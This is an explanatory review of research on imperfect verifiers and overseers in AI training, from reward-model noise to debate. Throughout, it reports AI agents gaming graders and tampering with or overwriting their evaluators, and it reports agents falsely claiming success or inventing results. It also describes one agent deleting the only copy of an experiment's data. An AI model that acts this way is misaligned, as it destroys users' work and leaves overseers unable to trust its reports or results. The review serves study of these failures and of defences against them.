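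Gupta and Joshi summarise audits of the programs that grade agents. One audit used SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of tasks in which agents fix real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. In another audit, of tool-use tasks graded by scripts, 13 frontier models exploited the graders at rates between 0% and 22.3%. The attacker's success shows that loopholes exist, but a policy in training might not find them.

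The tasks that developers use for training have similar flaws. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, studied agents that work through a command line. They had GPT-5.4 inspect the instructions, checker and setup of 14,399 synthetic tasks in a public collection called TMax. It found no defect in 35.8% of the tasks and judged that an agent could pass the checker on 40.4% without solving them. Only 10.1% and 3.3% of the tasks in two other collections were free of defects.

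Even these figures may be too favourable. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 tasks labelled as having a defect, but on only 6 of the 15 labelled as having none.

Yao and colleagues also describe individual false positives. In one task, the agent had to recover the text of a news ticker from a video. Its own reconstruction had a similarity of 0.37 to the correct text, below the required 0.85. But the correct text was in a file that the agent could read, so it copied the file and received full reward. In another task, the agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares software versions. The supplied program was broken and accepted every comparison. The agent noticed this, wrote a program that also accepted everything, and passed.

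Other checkers rejected correct work. One required a program's source code to contain the text "is_alphabetic". The agent used a similar function with a slightly different name, so it received no reward even though its output was exactly right. In another task, the formula in the instructions gave 0.664799, but the checker's reference value was 0.664815.

All four errors are systematic, but a policy could exploit some more widely than others. A wrong number in a checker affects one task, while a policy that learns to search for answer files could earn reward on many.

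### What happened when agents trained on these tasks?

Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of this kind, but the work of Yao and colleagues is at least a partial exception. They trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B on 3,500 randomly chosen TMax tasks and compared it with one trained on about 3,500 tasks that had passed the audit and that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least one of two attempts. The table gives scores out of 100 on four sets of command-line tasks.

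| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Random tasks | Filtered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Lite | 11.3 | 18.6 | 21.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 13.7 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 18.5 | 20.3 | 23.0 |
| Average | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.4 |

Most of the random tasks probably had defects, yet training on them produced three quarters of the improvement. The remaining gap of 1.7 points is small compared with the uncertainty. Over three seeds, the averages had standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points. Yao and colleagues report the same kind of spread for finished models from other groups, so these deviations probably come from repeated testing. The variation between training runs could be larger.

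The gap may also have causes other than faulty checkers. The filter removed tasks too hard for GPT-5.4, on which a much weaker agent would fail every attempt and learn nothing. It also removed tasks with missing files, ambiguous instructions or trivial solutions. The agent trained on filtered tasks received a small penalty for repeating itself, which improved its performance in a separate test. The paper does not report whether the other agent received the same penalty.

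A comparison on larger models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, has a similar problem. Training on the filtered tasks improved scores on Terminal-Bench-Lite by 106% more than training on all of TMax did, and scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 30% more. However, Yao and colleagues took the results for all of TMax from its creators' report and used a somewhat different setup for their own training.

None of these experiments compares bias with noise, because none added random errors to a reliable checker. The attempts were also short by current standards. The 8-billion-parameter agents could take at most 16 turns per attempt during training, and at most 64 turns or ten minutes in the tests.

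An earlier experiment in the same paper shows more clearly how an agent can exploit a reward. Using a collection they had not yet filtered, Yao and colleagues based half the reward on the share of tests passed and gave the other half only if all of them passed. An agent that started with a narrow range of skills improved on tasks like those in training but got worse on other benchmarks. Its outputs became shorter, and the researchers found that it had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished. An agent with broader skills improved on the other benchmarks under the same reward. The researchers suggest that this agent had less need for shortcuts, but it had also seen almost six times as many demonstrations.

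Some agents can alter the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu in which models solving short programming problems could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models' early attempts to cheat failed and became rarer, but they later resumed cheating and succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. Measuring a checker's error rate on ordinary answers would not predict this tampering.

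### Can an overseer find the step that went wrong?

Judging an attempt by its result does not identify the decision that caused a failure, and it can miss damage done on the way to a success. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 attempts by agents at software repair (28 steps on average), command-line tasks (33) and biological data analysis (10). The longest attempt took 200 steps. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each attempt, judging every decision by what the agent knew at the time.

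In one attempt that passed, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, the agent invented a result instead of computing it. If the designer would object to this behaviour, these passes are false positives, and training on them would reinforce the deletion or the invention along with the useful steps.

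After a first mistake, agents completed the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never noticed the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Mistakes therefore cluster, whereas the simplest calculations of long-task success assume they are independent. Some of the clustering may reflect differences between tasks, since a hard task can produce many wrong steps even if none causes the next.

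Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on feedback from the environment. Software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered when the environment exposed them. Agents on command-line tasks more often noticed that something was wrong but did not recover.

The researchers then asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in each attempt. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software repair and 32.3% on command-line tasks, and accuracy fell as attempts grew longer. The models were also biased, some towards flagging correct steps and others towards missing real mistakes. People agreed much better on where the first mistake was. Two annotators working separately reached an agreement of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

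These results make it risky to replace a single final verdict with a frontier model's score for every step. The model would often mark the wrong step as the error, and its tendency to score too strictly or too leniently would recur throughout the attempt.

Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters trained on the annotated attempts, located first mistakes more accurately than the frontier models. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts by an agent raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench by 8.4 points, to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench (2.4 points, to 78.0%) and on the biology tasks (3.1 points, to 53.2%). In these tests Scout only selected among finished attempts. A policy trained against Scout's scores would have many more chances to find Scout's errors.

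### Do agents fail at random or in a consistent direction?

An agent's own mistakes can also be divided into bias and noise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias², the squared error of its average behaviour, and variance, which measures how much single attempts differ from that average. They call variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its average behaviour is correct and all its error comes from inconsistency.

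On SWE-bench, it was recorded which software tests an agent's code passed. If an agent passes a test with probability q, its squared error on that test averages 1 − q, which is the sum of a bias part, (1 − q)², and a variance part, q(1 − q). The table applies these formulas to three hypothetical agents.

| Agent's behaviour | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
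| Always fails the same one test in ten | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Fails each test 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the second is erratic. The last two have the same variance, but it makes up 90% of one agent's error and 10% of the other's. Variance's share of the error can therefore rise without any increase in variance, because a fall in bias also raises it.

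Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repair, and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Hard questions tend to require longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter attempts at the same task. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts at both science questions and software repair, although accuracy was similar.

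The finding suggests that unusually long attempts tend to fail in inconsistent ways. It does not show that longer reasoning makes models erratic, because a model that has gone wrong may reason for longer as a result. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions, variance became a slightly smaller share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger models were not consistently more or less erratic. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions as model size increased. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or grew, though this trend was noisy. Another experiment used small models trained to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both bias and variance fell as these models got larger, but bias fell faster, so variance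 made up more of the remaining error.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than an agent's pursuit of the wrong goal. Their experiments provide little evidence about biased overseers, because they measured models' mistakes on tasks with well-defined answers. The researchers divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designer intended. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that if the objective is badly specified, it will dominate as more capable models reduce the other errors.

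A biased overseer can also lead a model to make erratic mistakes. The models that learned to write "python" and invent a program's output were responding to a consistent fault in the verifier, but they could have invented a different number each time. A measure based on how much the answers vary would count much of that error as variance. To trace the error to the overseer, a researcher would have to compare models trained with different verifiers.

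### Would reviewers catch systematic errors?

Some long tasks have no reliable checker. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research ends with an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

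Their argument starts from tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about a more powerful model in real use. Agents trained on people's judgments of such work can learn to make the errors that reviewers overlook. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but here developers might discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

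Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models produce misleading work on difficult tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many of them fairly easily today.

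They give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones, and the support for these reasons varies.

| Reason | Support |
|---|---|
| Training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Mainly argument; Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when RLHF made wrong answers more convincing |
| Agents make mistakes unlike those of people | A hypothetical example, and evidence that models can recognise who wrote a text |
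| Agents share weights and training data, so their errors are correlated | Argument; studies of AI judges found correlated errors on short tasks |
| Agents produce more research than people can check carefully | Argument, and a 2012 review of people's over-reliance on automation |
| People may be unable to follow some of the arguments | Argument about future systems |

Correlated errors can make a safety estimate overconfident even when each experiment is sound on its own. Suppose ten experiments would each miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would miss the model if it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Adding more experiments that rely on the same assumption would not bring it below 5%.

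Reviewers also often lack the material they need to check automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

METR recently asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This isn't reassuring about agents, but it is mildly reassuring about reviewers, since experts could evidently still recognise poor work of this kind. Reviewing will be harder when agents' proposals look good enough to use.

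Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic errors and Hägele and colleagues expect erratic ones, but both could be right because review changes the proportion of each. Suppose 90 of the agents' 100 mistakes are random slips and 10 are systematic errors, and reviewers catch 95% of the slips but only 10% of the systematic errors. On average, 4.5 slips and 9 systematic errors remain after review, so two thirds of the mistakes that reach the final safety estimate are systematic.

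## Which remedies work against noise, and which against bias?

Researchers have tested almost every remedy for verifier errors against only one kind of error, according to Gupta and Joshi. Nobody has shown that a single remedy handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Remedies for noise either average the errors out or use a known error rate to undo their effect. Neither method removes a bias, because that requires information from outside the biased judgments, such as trusted labels or an exact check.

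### More data and corrected losses

The simplest remedy for random label flips is to collect more labels. At a flip rate of 20%, this takes about 2.8 times as many as correct labels would require. The nearest equivalent in RLVR is to sample more answers per prompt. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by adding random errors to the verifier while training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Even with far more answers per prompt, the models stayed less accurate than those trained with a correct verifier.

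Another approach changes the training loss so that flips cancel on average. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. If L is the usual loss for a recorded label, L′ the loss for the opposite label and ε the flip rate, then

corrected loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 20% and the model gives the better answer a 90% chance of winning. The usual loss is 0.105 when the label is right and 2.303 when it is wrong. The corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. Since 80% of the labels are right, the corrected losses average 0.105, exactly what correct labels would have given.

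The correction removes the distortion but can't recover the lost information. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the learned policy's error is at most proportional to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Flipping 20% of the labels makes this bound 1.7 times as large, and bringing it back down takes the same 2.8 times as many comparisons. The proof assumes a simple form of policy, a starting model whose answers are varied enough, and uniform flips at a known rate. In experiments with randomly flipped labels, on film-review sentiment and assistant dialogues, the corrected loss did better than ordinary DPO. Developers who don't know the flip rate have to tune ε by trial.

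Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that needs only an upper limit on the flip rate. They prove that it still finds the right solution if the data are cleaner than assumed. However, they assume that without noise everyone would always choose the better answer. Under that assumption, pushing a preference to certainty does no harm.

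Real preferences are often close to even, and overestimating the flip rate does matter in those cases. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and random flips reduce this to 53%. Correcting for the true flip rate of 20% restores the 55%, and with it the full length bias. Correcting for a rate of 30% gives (0.53 − 0.3)/0.4 = 57.5%, which raises the reward gap in favour of length from 0.20 to 0.30.

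### Flip rates that differ between examples

Raters make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability that the label is flipped separately for each pair of answers. The estimate uses the answers' lengths, how improbable the text is under the model, and the gap between the model's implied rewards for the two answers. After a warm-up period, training alternates between improving these estimates and improving the policy. A pair with an estimated flip probability of 50% has no effect on the policy, and above 50% the method can train towards the opposite of the recorded label.

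Estimating how often raters err from the difference in length between two answers suits uneven noise better than bias. The estimate uses the size of the difference but ignores which answer is longer, so it can capture that raters err more often when lengths differ, but not that their errors favour the longer answer. Xu and colleagues attribute flipped labels to outside causes such as distraction, and treat people's underlying preferences as correct.

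The method also gives less weight to labels that contradict the policy's current predictions. At an estimated flip rate of 20%, a label to which the policy assigns a 90% probability keeps 73% of its usual weight, and one with a 10% probability keeps 23%. If the policy has learned to favour long answers, correct labels in favour of short ones would lose the most weight.

### Correcting a verifier's rewards

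Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections for RLVR. The *backward* correction adjusts the reward itself so that it is right on average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.7, so a pass gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a fail gets −0.14. Good outputs pass 80% of the time and average a reward of 1, while bad outputs pass 10% of the time and average 0. The difference between a pass and a fail is 1/J, so at J = 0.1 the correction multiplies the effect of every verdict, right or wrong, by ten. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction, so developers have to apply it after normalising.

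The *forward* correction reweights the training updates and needs only the false negative rate (FNR). Gupta and Joshi report that developers can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

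El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples. Correcting for them improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. In tests with simulated noise, a small Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a side effect of the correction, which the researchers think could be regularisation.

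These methods fail when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang replaced half of an answer key with the model's own wrong answers and gave the forward correction the true noise rates. It did about as well as GRPO without the correction, and at least 3 points worse than training on a correct key. On database queries with real annotation errors, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on data with the errors fixed. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, training with the correction was significantly worse than training without it.

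For example, suppose half the tasks have a wrong key, and 30% of the policy's wrong answers on those tasks match that key. If each task gets equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the average J is 0.35, and the backward correction divides every reward difference by 0.35.

| Tasks | FPR | FNR | J | Signal after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.86 |
| Wrong key | 30% | 100% | −0.3 | −0.86 |
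| All tasks | 15% | 50% | 0.35 | 1 |

The signal is now exactly right on average, but training still pushes the policy towards the mistake on half the tasks, and harder than before. The forward correction has the same weakness because it also applies one rate to every task. A developer would have to find out which keys are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked on wrong keys.

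Exploitable errors cause a similar problem over time. As the policy learns the loophole, J can approach zero, and the formula then breaks down. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Averaging several reward models or judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times on human comparisons, then used the resulting reward models to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts.

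| Reward used to choose the summary | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons was used to pick the winners, so a bias shared by all the reward models would have counted as quality.

Policies trained against the ensembles still exploited errors that the reward models shared. After training, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction on text unlike their training data.

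Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement between judges doesn't reveal such errors. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and an independent part u. For a panel of k judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula at all. The table compares two panels of five whose judges are equally accurate individually.

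| Errors | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mostly shared | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Judges on the second panel disagree a tenth as much as those on the first, yet the variance of their average error is 4.6 times as large. No analysis of the scores alone can find the error the judges share. If every judge scores long answers 0.2 too high, the scores look the same as they would if long answers were 0.2 better.

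Searching for high scores makes the shared error matter more. If errors are light-tailed, the best-scoring of N answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln N), where v is the variance of the panel's average error, apart from any constant offset. With 1,000 answers, this limit is 1.7 for the first panel and 3.6 for the second.

Afrin and Shihab also had five real judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 points more than the average for individual judges. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37% of the problems. None of five alternatives, including taking the lowest score and using only the best judge, was clearly better than the plain average. The answers came from a very weak model, so answers from stronger models might give different results.

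Rentschler and Roberts (2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without an answer key. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, at first the model itself, would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

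Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators built on different models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the policy found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Showing the evaluator the true answer on some prompts worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included it and declined only slightly when 1% did. These fractions are surprisingly small, given that Egashira and colleagues needed a correct verifier on every second update to prevent the worst collapse in their experiments.

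The logarithmic reward may be one reason. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% increases the reward by only about 0.1. An evaluator that has access to the true answer might give a wrong solution a probability of 0.01%, which lowers the reward by about 9. If this happened on even one prompt in a hundred, the loss would nearly cancel the gain on all the others.

### Tracing a bias to particular labels

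A small set of trusted comparisons can also help find biased labels in a large dataset. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of trusted loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers approximated it.

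The researchers planted a length bias in 15,000 comparisons of assistant answers by flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 in which it was helpful and objective.

The method ranked a randomly chosen planted label above a randomly chosen other label 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other methods that scored each label reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. At the same false-alarm rate, the method also found more of the planted labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

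Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original dataset, without planted errors, and had people check the results.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to recheck. Flipping all 100 suspicious labels automatically would correct 47 mistakes and introduce 38.

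As few as 50 trusted comparisons can be enough, but they have to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The developer also has to suspect a particular bias in advance, as with Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten training pairs and Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty. A trusted set that favours short answers will make labels for long answers look suspicious, whether or not the extra length was useful.

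Min and colleagues used the same approach in a simulation to correct an overseer's habits. A simulated novice labelled 8,218 pairs of answers and a simulated expert labelled 432. Both saw the same scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted them differently. Adjusting the novice's weights according to which labels helped or hurt on the expert's comparisons raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. A real novice might also misjudge correctness, which could not happen in the simulation.

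Developers can repair a faulty verifier in a similarly targeted way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, who searched for short strings that made an AI judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a fresh search found new strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

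### How would anyone know that the careful overseer is right?

All these repairs rely on a more careful overseer, whether a person, a stronger model or an exact check. In an audit, that overseer rejudges a random sample of the policy's outputs, and the developer looks for features of the outputs that the two overseers judge differently. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates at the start and end of training, since the outputs change in between.

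Zhu and Kang used an AI judge to help remove correct answers from their set of wrong ones. They checked its work by hand, and in their final check of 100 examples they found no mistakes. If the true error rate were above 3%, a clean sample of 100 would occur less than 5% of the time. To bring that 3% limit down to 0.1%, they would have needed about 3,000 checks without a mistake.

For the database queries, one researcher proposed each correction and another verified it independently. A third person had to settle a disagreement only twice. Independent verification protects well against slips, but two people who misread a question in the same way would still agree, so Afrin and Shihab's argument about panels applies to careful overseers too.

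Afrin and Shihab suggest comparing judges with two outside measures of quality, or *anchors*. With a single anchor, the developer can't tell its noise from an error that all the judges share. If two anchors have independent errors, the developer can cancel their noise by multiplying a judge's deviation from one by its deviation from the other. The method works best when the anchors are of different types, such as an exact verifier and an AI judge.

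Good anchors are scarce where they would be most useful. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different model families as possible anchors. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. Even on mathematics, where exact answers were available, 80 pairs of answers were too few for a useful guarantee, and the researchers estimate that around 100,000 pairs would be needed.

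A policy can also learn to fool the auditor. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against AI judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' outputs also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. An overseer's record on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that it will recognise outputs optimised to look good. Tasks with exact answers or planted errors are a better test, but developers still have to assume that the result carries over to other tasks.

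### Errors in unknown places

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed a way for *debate* to tolerate human errors without finding them. In debate, two AI systems argue over a claim, and people answer the smaller questions on which the argument depends. If people consistently get a question wrong, asking it again doesn't help, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

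Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming which ones. In a debate, Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answer with anything he likes whenever the debate reaches one of them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every set of errors of that size.

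Suppose ε is 1% and each question makes up 0.2% of the total, so Bob can rewrite five answers. He can defeat an argument that depends on a single human answer, but not one that depends on the majority of 11 answers if all 11 support Alice, because six would still support her after his changes.

What a 1% human error rate guarantees depends on whether it applies to the questions people normally receive or to the ones trained debaters end up asking. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that are very rare in ordinary life, and all of them could fall within the 1% that people get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low one in debates. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

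The proposal is also hard to put into practice, because Bob's set may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, asking that copy whether to reject each question, and resetting it every time. Sampling questions from the chosen distribution would check that the copy doesn't reject too many. But the copy would need to work out its whole strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

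Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that nobody can measure ε by experiment on questions with no known answers, which include many of the questions that matter most.

Dai's other objection used an analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If ε is a share of all possible programs, the few relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could rewrite the oracle's answers about every relevant program. Alice would then struggle to win unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob chooses which answers to rewrite after seeing the claim, and asked whether that was right.

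Irving replied with two ways to set ε. On some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can give better answers. If the distribution of questions is known, comparing these with ordinary answers gives some evidence about the error rate. Alternatively, in an option Irving conceded "isn't amazing", developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

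The first option depends on the larger team being right. The second would show how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, which may be less than people actually make. Dai's analogy raises a separate problem that remains even when ε is known exactly. The problem is most serious for specialised claims that depend on a few closely related questions, since Bob could rewrite all the relevant answers even if ε is very small.
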